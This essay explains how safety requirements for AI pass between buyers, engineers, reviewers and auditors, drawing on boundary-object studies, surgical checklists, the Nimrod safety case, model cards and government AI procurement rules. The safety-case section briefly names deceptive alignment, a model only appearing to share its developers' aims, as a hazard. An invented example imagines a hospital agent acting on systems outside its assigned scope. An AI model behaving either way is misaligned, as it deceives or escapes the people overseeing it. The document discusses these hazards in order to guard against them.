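# Shared safety artifacts in organisations that build and use advanced AI: procurement questions, release gates, review norms, incident thresholds and audit routines

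## How one safety requirement passes between buyers, engineers, reviewers and auditors

A shared safety artifact, or cross-role artifact, is a document, rule or record that people in different jobs use to pass on a safety requirement. Organisations that build or use advanced AI depend on them because the people who care about a requirement rarely work together. The buyer who first asks for it may have left the project by the time an engineer configures the system, and the auditor who checks it a year later may have met neither of them. At each handoff, or transfer of responsibility from one role or organisation to another, the receiving side learns about the requirement mostly from what somebody wrote down.

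Six roles matter most. Procurement staff choose suppliers and negotiate contracts. Engineers build the system or connect a purchased one to the organisation's own software. Safety staff work out what could go wrong and which tests would reveal it. A release authority, which may be an executive or a committee, decides whether the system goes into use. Incident responders act when something goes wrong with it. Auditors, who took no part in the work, check whether everyone else did what they had agreed to do.

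Real organisations divide this work among more teams. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, a reference guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, list nineteen functional teams that play a part in adopting AI, including supply-chain staff, who vet suppliers, and the chief executive, who makes the final approval decisions. The list has no separate entry for incident response or audit, although the guide treats response and independent validation as activities. The guide draws on 7,741 recommendations from 52 earlier documents, so organisations have plenty of advice, but they often lack a statement of who should follow it. Crichton and colleagues complain that many frameworks omit roles and responsibilities altogether, though they don't name individual positions themselves because organisations differ so much.

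Safety requirements pass between buyers, engineers, reviewers and auditors through five kinds of artifact. A procurement question is one a buyer requires a supplier to answer, with evidence, before or during a contract. A release gate is a decision point that a model or system can pass only when it meets stated conditions and a named person or body approves. A review norm is a rule or settled habit about who reviews a change, what evidence they use, how much time they get and what power they have to stop it. An incident threshold is the stated level of harm or misbehaviour at which someone must escalate or report the incident, or stop the activity. An audit routine is a repeated check, by people who did not do the work, that the organisation met its requirements and that this had the intended effect.

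### One invented requirement in five forms

In this invented example, a hospital group buys an AI agent to reschedule appointments. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The requirement is that *this agent must not act on systems outside its assigned scope*, and the scope consists of the booking database and the service that texts patients. Nobody at the hospital would object to this requirement, but it can't be tested as written because it doesn't specify whether reading a pharmacy record counts as acting, or who assigns the scope. The table gives five versions that people could use.

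| Artifact | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Procurement question | List every system the agent can reach with the access we would give it. Send the logs of tests in which the agent had both a reason and an opportunity to go beyond its scope, for the version you propose to sell us. |
| Release gate | Version 4.2 may go live with access to the booking database and the message service only. The head of safety confirms that tests of this version, in this configuration, showed no action on any other system, reading included. The chief operating officer signs. The approval lapses after 90 days, or on any change of model, tools or access. |
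| Review norm | A reviewer from outside the team compares every change to the agent's tools or permissions with the approved scope list. The reviewer has two working days and may block the change. |
| Incident threshold | Any attempt to act on a system outside the list, successful or not, goes to the duty responder within 15 minutes. The duty responder may suspend the agent without asking anyone. |
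| Audit routine | Each quarter an auditor draws a sample of the agent's logged actions, compares them with the scope list in force on each date, and traces every mismatch to an escalation and a decision. |

Each role has to add something that the next cannot supply for itself. Engineers need evidence from procurement that is tied to a version. They can compare a list of reachable systems with their own network, but they cannot check a supplier's bare assurance that the agent respects its scope. The engineers then record the configuration they installed, because the supplier tested with its own accounts and the hospital's accounts may give the agent access to more systems. Safety staff attach test results for that configuration, perhaps within a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). The release authority names an owner for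 the scope list and sets an expiry date. The date matters because suppliers update their models, and results for version 4.2 are weak evidence about version 4.3.

Reviewers and responders need the authority to call a halt as much as they need information. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision, and a reviewer who may only comment does not have one. The invented threshold also covers failed attempts, because a rule about successful actions alone would keep these near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, from the responder. The auditor depends on everyone else, because a log entry showing that the agent read a pharmacy record proves little until the auditor knows which scope list applied that day, who owned it and whether anyone had granted an exception.

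### Cooperation without agreement

An engineer reads the scope list as a configuration, a lawyer as a commitment and an auditor as a standard to check against. Sociologists call something that several groups use together but interpret differently a boundary object. Star and Griesemer introduced the term in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. The museum's first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution, but most of the people he relied on had other aims. Annie Alexander, the museum's founder and patron, wanted a record of a vanishing California. Amateur collectors loved the outdoors and wanted their conservation work to count for something, and trappers wanted money.

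They cooperated anyway, and Star and Griesemer's central claim is that they did so without first reaching consensus. A boundary object must be flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs, but stable enough for every group to recognise as the same thing. One of their examples is the outline of California. The collectors' maps showed campsites and trails inside it, the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, and the border was the same on both. The hospital's scope list works similarly. Another type of boundary object is the standardised form that collectors filled in when they obtained an animal, a close forerunner of the supplier questionnaire.

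The forms worked together with exact methods that Grinnell laid down for preserving specimens, labelling them and taking field notes. He kept these methods simple enough for people who knew no evolutionary theory, and collectors could have their own reasons for following them. Even so, Alexander complained in a letter that she could hardly persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull the museum wanted. A supplier causes a similar problem by sending a summary of test results without the logs, because the buyer receives the right kind of document but the next person can't use it for their purpose.

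Star (2010), in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !*, observed that much of the later literature had concentrated on flexible interpretation and paid less attention to the working arrangements around the object. Star and Griesemer's evidence is also limited, because they chose a single museum that succeeded and, as they acknowledge, the surviving records favour its managers over its collectors and trappers. Lutters and Ackerman (2007), in *Beyond Boundary Objects*, applied the idea to safety work by examining its role among aircraft service engineers, whose answers to repair requests stayed on record.

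### When the groups have no shared standard yet

Lee (2007) argues in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* that researchers had begun to call everything that moves between groups a boundary object, including things that failed to inform the people who received them. She points to Bechky's fieldwork at a maker of semiconductor equipment, where assemblers found the engineers' drawings too abstract to use until someone explained them or produced a physical part. In Lee's account, the original concept depends on existing standards. Groups that are new to each other have no such standards, and they use documents to negotiate what the standards should be. She calls these documents boundary negotiating artifacts.

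Her evidence comes from more than two hundred hours with a team designing a travelling exhibition about dogs for a natural history museum. The scientific curators wrote a long narrative, with a chapter for each section and suggestions for pictures and wall panels. They regarded this document as the plan, while the educators regarded it as raw material. The educators believed that their professional duty was to shorten and simplify, because a diligent visitor spends about twenty minutes in a whole exhibition. One curator was stunned to find that the staff were removing and changing whole concepts.

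In another case from the same project, an exhibit designer made a table to show the graphic artists which image belonged with which label. It looked like a standard form, but she invented the column names as she went along and had to explain to the artists how to read it. Lee therefore does not count it as a boundary object, though she says it came very close.

Lee watched one team on one exhibition, and she presents routine and non-routine work as a continuum, so not every document belongs in one category or the other. The distinction still matters for a buyer of AI agents. Hospitals have long asked who can log in to a database, and suppliers know what the question means. The meaning of an agent "acting on" a system is less settled. The first draft of the invented procurement question is therefore probably a negotiating artifact. A buyer who sends it out as a finished form may collect forty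 answers to a question that each supplier understood differently. Talking through two or three awkward examples would be more useful at that stage.

### What car makers learned about keeping shared documents alive

A shared document needs upkeep even after its users agree on what it means. *Boundary Objects and their Use in Agile Systems Engineering* (Wohlrab, Pelliccione and colleagues, 2019) investigated this with 53 practitioners at six automotive companies, most of which were moving to agile methods, meaning short development cycles, autonomous teams and less paperwork. The researchers ran interviews and focus groups, then sent out a questionnaire that received 31 usable responses.

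They recommend distinguishing documents that several groups share, such as architecture descriptions and high-level requirements, from those that matter only within one team. The shared architecture models and requirements had degraded, partly because it was unclear who owned them. One chief architect had expected the newly autonomous teams to look after the complete product, but found that they concentrated on their own deliverables. A product owner described functions that changed after consultants were replaced, because the new consultants did not understand those functions.

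People did update one kind of artifact, the models they used to generate code, because an outdated model meant software that did not work. The hospital could similarly make the scope list the file that sets the agent's permissions, so that neglecting it causes a visible fault. But a Scrum master (the person who runs an agile team's process) warned that such models record how something works and omit why. The file would need a sentence beside it explaining the limits, or a future engineer might add the pharmacy system for convenience and see no reason not to.

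Wohlrab and colleagues offer six guidelines. For shared documents, they advise staff to decide together which ones are shared and who is responsible for them, re-examine them often, bring together representatives of the affected teams for each one, and start with a lightweight version that matures over time. They add that a released, numbered version can act as a contract between groups that work in different ways. The remaining guidelines concern documents internal to a team, and respondents disagreed about the one to write these as late as possible. Testers and architects rated it very or extremely valuable, while requirements engineers and product owners gave it moderate or little value. Only four respondents were sceptical, too few to conclude much from the split, but their worry seems right for safety evidence, because a release authority cannot weigh a test report that has not been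 written.

The study measured whether practitioners agreed with the guidelines, not whether cars became safer. Its authors call for further studies before anyone applies the findings to other industries.

### The same ideas in AI regulation

The most direct application to AI concerns regulatory sandboxes, which under the European Union's AI Act are controlled settings where a national authority supervises and advises a company developing an AI system. In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) treat both the AI system and the legal requirement as boundary objects. The same requirement may be a specification to build to, an obligation to meet or a benchmark to measure against, depending on who reads it. In their running example, a small company developing recruitment software must work out what counts as sufficient robustness or human oversight.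 The company proposes tests, the authority responds, and over several rounds they settle on a provisional meaning.

They draw on two existing technical frameworks, one of which Buscemi had proposed with colleagues, to derive what a good negotiating artifact needs in this setting. It needs a machine-readable core that encodes the requirements and test objectives, views that suit each role, and traceable results that people can reuse in the next round. A record of versions also helps show when the parties have probably reached a stable reading, because the changes from one round to the next become very small.

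*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to reduce misunderstanding between the groups involved in assessing AI systems. It describes companies that understand their own systems but struggle to choose tests and interpret the results, and national authorities that know the law but in some countries have no technical expertise in assessing AI. Independent test specialists can run the assessment, but they need the other groups to say what a result means. For example, an object detector that is right 99% of the time may be good enough for a security camera but unacceptable for spotting pedestrians from a self-driving car. The team designed the tool over three rounds but left the qualitative evaluation for later, so there is no evidence yet that it reduces misunderstanding.

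Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty, within reasonable bounds, is necessary because regulators and companies learn by negotiating over it, and would learn less if the meaning were fixed too early. That is plausible for a sandbox, where a supervisor is present, but much harder to accept for an agent that is already rescheduling patients. A workable compromise is to leave the meaning open while the parties draft, freeze it in a numbered version at the release gate, and require them to reopen it at the expiry date.

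### Four ways to lose the requirement

Sometimes nobody asks for the requirement, either because they don't know to ask or because it would mean more work for them. If the hospital's questionnaire predates agents and covers only privacy and uptime, the supplier has no reason to test for scope, and the release authority has no reason to expect a result. On Lee's exhibition project, the educators discouraged a designer from showing the curators one of his sketches because they feared that the curators would insist on it and that they would have to do the extra work themselves. He showed it anyway, and the curators did insist.

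A requirement can also change meaning when it passes from one group to another, as the curators' narrative did. If the supplier takes "act" to mean writing or deleting data and the hospital takes it to mean any access, both can sign in good faith. The supplier's clean test results will then be accurate, but they won't show whether the system meets the requirement as the hospital understands it.

The requirement may also have no owner. The engineer who maintained the scope list moves to another department, the list still describes version 4.2, and each team assumes another has taken it over. The car makers' experience suggests that this is ordinary and requires no bad intent.

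Finally, the person who receives an alert may not be allowed to act on it. At three in the morning, the duty responder sees the alert, understands it and has the current list open, but only the product manager, who is probably asleep, can suspend the agent. Research on boundary objects helps less here because it is mostly about how groups come to understand one another. Alexander funded the Berkeley museum, approved its spending in minute detail, and hired and fired its staff, so the museum did not face this problem in the same form.

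## Checklists, safety cases and model documentation before 2023

Surgeons have tried to measure whether a shared document prevents harm, which the studies of museums and car makers did not do. They could try because hospitals count deaths and complications, and thousands of hospitals adopted the same document within a few years. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. A surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud during three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items concern technical steps, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the incision. Others require everyone to give their name and role, the surgeon to describe the critical steps and expected blood loss, and the anaesthesia and nursing staff to raise their own concerns. Each pause resembles a small release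 gate, although none of the items names a person who may stop the operation.

### Eight hospitals, then a province

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals, from Toronto to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards, each until discharge or for up to 30 days. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications became less common at every hospital, though the fall was statistically significant at only three. At the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance.

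Along with the checklist, local investigators received data on their own hospital's weak points, and the researchers visited every site. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where patients often got them late. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%.

It is harder to explain how the checklist produced the rest of the improvement. The researchers tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. But at one hospital that share barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%, while complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% although no patient received all six steps in either period, but several individual steps had improved a great deal there. The new team briefings may have helped, but nobody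 could measure how well staff carried them out. Haynes and colleagues also could not rule out the Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know someone is watching.

A much larger test came from Ontario, which from July 2010 made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths.

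The study covered more than 200,000 operations, enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals. It does not rule out a modest benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase.

### Why the results differed

Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought the likely reason was that Ontario's hospitals had not used the checklist. His editorial on the study, as reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, cited British observers who found 55% compliance with the checks before surgery and 9% with those after it. Ontario's hospitals reported at least 98% compliance in every period after June 2010. Nobody audited those figures, according to Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, a reply by four critics of the Ontario study. Two of them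 had led Toronto's part of the WHO study. One of the two had also been surgeon-in-chief at the institution where the Ontario study's lead author worked, and he recalled surgeons there who needed repeated reminders to take the exercise seriously.

Video recordings give good reason to distrust self-reported compliance. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the medical records of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with video of the same operations. Staff completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. The final check was recorded for 93% of the operations but took place in 80%. The observers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so they would have missed silent checks, although the checklist is meant to make people speak. The study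 covered one operating room, and everyone in it had agreed to be filmed, which may have made them more careful than usual.

A larger Belgian study of 212 procedures found a similar gap. It also found that surgeons with more experience of the procedure were less likely to complete the checklist. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study, Turley and Brindle (2026) point out that in an ordinary administrative audit, the person who reports compliance belongs to the team that did the checklist and may be under pressure to report a good result.

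But poor implementation can't be the whole explanation. Of Ontario's 101 hospitals, 97 had used a special intervention or educational programme when they introduced the checklist. Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they tried periods longer than the three months that Leape thought too short to see an effect. The fall in deaths was also not significant among emergency patients or inpatients, which counts against the Longwoods critics' suspicion that low-risk day surgery had hidden a benefit for sicker patients. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients in which staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate in that study went from 0.9% to 1.0%, although infections after colorectal surgery roughly halved.

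The other main explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. That study had no control group, although the Longwoods reply calls it controlled. It compared the same hospitals at two times, so anything else that improved in the meantime would have made the checklist look more effective. The reply also misreads the Ontario study's P value of 0.07 as 93% confidence that 70 people died because hospitals had not used the checklist. A P value does not give the probability that an explanation is true. Urbach and colleagues add that with thousands of hospitals adopting checklists, some will improve by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those cases.

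In 2014, no randomised trial had shown that the World Health Organization's surgical checklist worked. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, reported a trial that introduced it to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses in which deaths were about a quarter lower with the checklist. Most of the underlying studies were observational, and he rated confidence in all three reviews as critically low.

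The checklist probably helps teams that use it properly, though by less than the 2009 figures suggest. Requiring compliance reports probably does more to increase reporting than proper use. An AI company that counts completed review forms has the same kind of evidence as Ontario did. It would probably learn more by observing a small sample of reviews.

### How a safety case works

A checklist suits work whose steps people already know. It is less useful for new kinds of systems whose dangers nobody has fully listed, and engineers in several industries write safety cases for these. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

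A safety case starts with a claim about a system in a stated setting. For the invented hospital agent, the claim might be that version 4.2 is acceptably safe for rescheduling appointments with access to the booking database and the message service. The writers break this into smaller claims, such as that the agent will not act on any other system, and support each with evidence. The argument explains why the evidence is enough. A reviewer could accept a report of 500 clean tests and still reject the argument if the tests used a different version or different permissions from the hospital's, or gave the agent no reason to act on another system.

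Many engineers draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. Claims appear as goals, and lines lead down from them through the reasoning to references to specific data or results. By 2014 three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation, according to a source that Feakins and colleagues cite. Feakins and colleagues criticise one proposed AI safety case for linking the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly to evidence, with no argument in between. The reader has to guess why the evidence justifies such a broad claim.

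The argument in a safety case should rest on a process of risk management. Engineers list the hazards (potential sources of harm) and estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and track the remaining work in a hazard log. A named duty holder then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the duty holder stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

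### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that leaking fuel had most likely ignited on a hot air duct, and that this danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

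BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident. Haddon-Cave regarded it as the best chance to catch the flaw. He found that the people involved had assumed from the beginning that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, and so they documented a conclusion they already held. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave the Ministry the impression that it had finished the work.

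Two other organisations could have noticed. The ministry's project team had delegated the task to a fairly junior person without enough supervision. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports. The safety case's author, customer and independent adviser could therefore each believe that somebody else had examined it closely.

Haddon-Cave wanted shorter and more accessible documents, written by people who knew the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for danger instead of setting out to prove safety. The name did not catch on, and Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. They also object to a recent proposal that AI regulators should read a risk case alongside each safety case, because Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases.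 This objection is weaker than their others, because an opposing document by a separate team could expose the kind of assumption that misled the Nimrod's assessors, whatever the term first meant.

### What AI developers could take from the tradition

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, grew quickly after 2024. Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the practice. Many of the proposed cases focus on the decision to deploy a finished model, and the argument that it is safe rests on the developer's tests not finding a serious problem. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing it by firing birds at it is only one of many steps.

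A safety case in the older tradition would begin before training, with choices about data and architecture, and continue until the developer retires the model. OpenAI has since proposed safety cases for training runs, which would move the argument earlier. The top claim in Feakins and colleagues' sample argument is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They examine two hazardous events, one in which the model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and one, known as deceptive alignment, in which it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, they ask for evidence from development, deployment and the period after deployment.

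Feakins and colleagues also want developers to define hazards more consistently. One well-known framework counts only catastrophic harm, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes hazardous only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who decides. A developer that logs only catastrophic hazards may have no record of the smaller failures that would have warned it of larger ones.

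Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", the rubber-stamping that safety engineers have long criticised. This answers him only in part, because the British defence industry had the proper methods available and still produced the Nimrod safety case, and an AI company could do the same.

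Feakins and colleagues also leave a gap in their treatment of extreme risks. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite, and they suggest that the "as low as reasonably practicable" standard eases the difficulty. It's hard to see how, because if the harm is effectively infinite, no expense or effort to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate, and the duty holder would never have grounds to stop. Someone has to set a limit on the acceptable probability before the standard can help. They support their proposals with an illustrative case and the experience of other industries, but nobody has yet shown that an AI safety case built this way prevents harm.

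### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

While engineers in older industries were arguing about safety cases, people in machine learning often used a dataset or model without knowing where it came from or what its makers had tested. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that the creators of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains and how they collected it. They modelled the format on the sheets that accompany electronic components.

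*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to trained models. A model card gives test results separately for different groups of people and conditions, because a good average can hide poor performance on, for example, older faces. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), from IBM, is modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a company states that its product meets a standard or specification. A FactSheet describes a complete AI service, which may combine several models and datasets.

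The last column of the table below is a judgement about who would miss each group of fields most.

| Document | Fields | Who needs them most |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Motivation, composition, collection | Safety staff looking for missing groups or problems with consent |
| Datasheet | Cleaning and labelling | Engineers who train a model on the data |
| Datasheet | Uses, distribution | Procurement staff checking whether the licence and purpose fit |
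| Datasheet | Maintenance | Auditors who need to know which version was current |
| Model card | Model details, including version and contact | Procurement staff and incident responders |
| Model card | Intended use, ethical considerations, caveats | The release authority |
| Model card | Factors, metrics, results by group | Safety staff and reviewers |
| Model card | Training and evaluation data | Auditors checking whether the tests were fair |
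| FactSheet | Purpose, performance | Procurement staff comparing suppliers |
| FactSheet | Safety, security | Safety staff and engineers |
| FactSheet | Lineage of models and data | Incident responders and auditors tracing a fault |

These fields would help the invented hospital a good deal. Its staff could learn from a model card that the supplier tested the agent only on appointment data from adults. But the original model card has no field for the name of the person who approved the model, the date the approval lapses or the conditions under which someone must switch the model off. It informs people in different roles without giving any of them the authority to make a decision. Researchers who proposed internal algorithm audits from 2020 onwards made such documents part of a wider checking process.

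### What practitioners wanted from checklists and guidelines

Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners, the intended users, to design a fairness checklist for AI products in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Many organisations had published ethical principles by then, but these were too abstract for product teams to apply. Fairness work often depended on individual advocates who raised concerns on their own initiative. A checklist could give them a recognised reason and a regular time to raise those concerns.

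The practitioners also worried that colleagues would treat a checklist as boxes to tick. They preferred one that prompted discussion and fitted their existing work, so the final version follows the stages of a product, from the first idea through launch to later changes. The researchers did not test whether teams that used it built fairer products. As in surgery, much would depend on whether managers gave people time for the discussion.

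*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) describes a different difficulty. The researchers collected 280 design recommendations from companies including Microsoft, Google and Apple, then interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. In conventional software teams, a designer specifies what users will see, an engineer builds it, and neither needs to know much about the other's methods.

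That division does not work with AI. The researchers give the example of a to-do list that creates tasks automatically from a person's email. The designer has to help the engineer decide which emails belong in the training data, what counts as a task and what the user should see when the model is wrong. To do this, the designer needs to know how the model behaves.

Successful teams in the study got round the problem by improvising documents that expose technical details a clean specification would hide. Subramonyam and colleagues call these documents leaky abstractions. The teams also waited longer before committing to a solution. The documents resemble the boundary negotiating artifacts that Lee described at the museum. The findings come from interviews, so they cannot establish that the documents caused the teams' success, but they suggest that a short, standard model card may hide details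 an engineer needs.

### Empty sections and falling scores

Developers' model cards described how a model was built far more often than how it might fail, although a release authority needs to know more about possible failures. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI*, examined cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About three-quarters of the cards had a completed section on training, but only around one in six had one on evaluation or on limitations. About 2% covered environmental impact.

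The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately. If better documentation attracts users, developers have a commercial reason to write it. The result is weak evidence about the largest companies, whose customers often buy access to models they cannot download.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores major developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, and 58 in the second, in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reported an average of 40. Part of the fall may come from revised indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

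The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. This is almost the reverse of the pattern on Hugging Face, where developers filled in the training section most often. Commercial developers may fear competitors or lawsuits in a way that someone sharing a small free model does not. For a buyer, the lack of information about use after release is probably more serious, because a supplier's own tests cannot show how a model behaves in thousands of other organisations.

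The scores also varied widely, with IBM receiving 95 out of 100 and xAI and Midjourney receiving 14 each. IBM's researchers had proposed FactSheets years earlier, though the index does not establish that FactSheets caused the high score. IBM's result shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. But the index measures only disclosure, so a buyer still has to judge whether the tests were any good.

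## Procurement questions and contract terms for AI, 2019–2026

A customer can refuse to pay until a developer answers questions about what it chose to leave off its model card. Governments buy a lot of software, and from 2019 several tried to use that leverage on AI. Some wrote questions that suppliers or officials had to answer before a purchase. Others wrote contract terms, which matter more than the questions once the supplier starts changing the product.

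### Canada turns answers into duties

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has been in effect for federal departments since April 2019. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The senior official in charge of a programme must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes into production, and must publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that officials fill in themselves, but for a purchased system they need the supplier's help with much of it.

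The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it. The risk answers carry different weights and add up to a percentage of the highest possible score. Each quarter of the scale is a level, from I to IV. At levels I and II the system may make decisions without direct human involvement, while at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Higher levels also require more peer review and fuller explanations for the people affected. An early government draft guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, required no approval at level I but specific authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at level IV.

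Earning at least 80% of the mitigation points reduces a system's risk score by 15%. A system that scored 55% would then drop from level III to level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. The reduction gives departments a reason to plan safeguards, but it also rewards them for describing safeguards that may not work.

Fenwick McKelvey, a communications researcher, warned early on that a questionnaire is a limited way to evaluate anything and that the score leaves room for interpretation, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The only assessment departments had submitted by then came from the Treasury Board itself. Officials have since revised the questions and the scoring, as World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes.

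According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a significant modification to a system requires a new assessment, even if the department bought the system. But the department usually depends on the supplier to tell it that a bought system has been modified.

### Shared terms for European buyers and US cities

European public buyers write such duties into the contract. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission drafted model contractual clauses for AI in 2023, drawing on earlier terms from the city of Amsterdam, and revised them in March 2025. One version covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version covers all others. The high-risk version requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the contract, document its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and meet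 agreed levels of accuracy and robustness. It also allows the buyer to audit the supplier's compliance.

The clauses are attached to an ordinary contract, which must still cover payment, delivery and liability. The buyer can use the annexes to describe the intended purpose and the measures it expects. A hospital that writes only "scheduling" in the purpose annex gets very little protection, because almost anything the agent does could count as scheduling.

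In the United States, San José led the creation of the GovAI Coalition in 2023. The coalition consists mostly of local governments and is unrelated to the British research centre GovAI. Its AI FactSheet is a short form with fields similar to those of IBM's FactSheets. Suppliers use it to describe the system's purpose, training and test data, performance, bias and update procedure, and the conditions in which it works well or badly. Asking where a system works badly is useful because model cards often omit limitations. A common form also gives a small town some of the bargaining power of a large group, since a supplier can prepare one set of answers for many customers.

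Procurement questions and contract terms don't help when a purchase never reaches the procurement office. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed employees of seven US cities and found that the cities often acquired AI outside the conventional purchasing process, for example when a tool was free or too cheap to require a formal tender. A city would probably find more of these tools by asking its IT staff what they had connected to its systems than by adding questions to the procurement form.

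### Federal memoranda from 2024 to 2026

In autumn 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, issued M-24-18, a memorandum on buying AI. It required agencies to include incident reporting in contracts for AI that could affect people's rights or safety, generally with a 72-hour deadline for serious incidents. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revise the memorandum to fit a policy of American AI dominance, according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

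The replacement, M-25-22, followed in April. It put more weight on competition and speed but still covered the whole life of a contract. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* lists directives on monitoring performance, avoiding dependence on one supplier, and collaborating across an agency's functions.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article about companion memoranda on agencies' own use of AI, calls them "intermediate instruments" that convert principles into structures and procedures. The same description fits the purchasing memoranda. But these bind agencies, and a supplier owes the government only what its contract contains, so someone still has to write their requirements into contracts.

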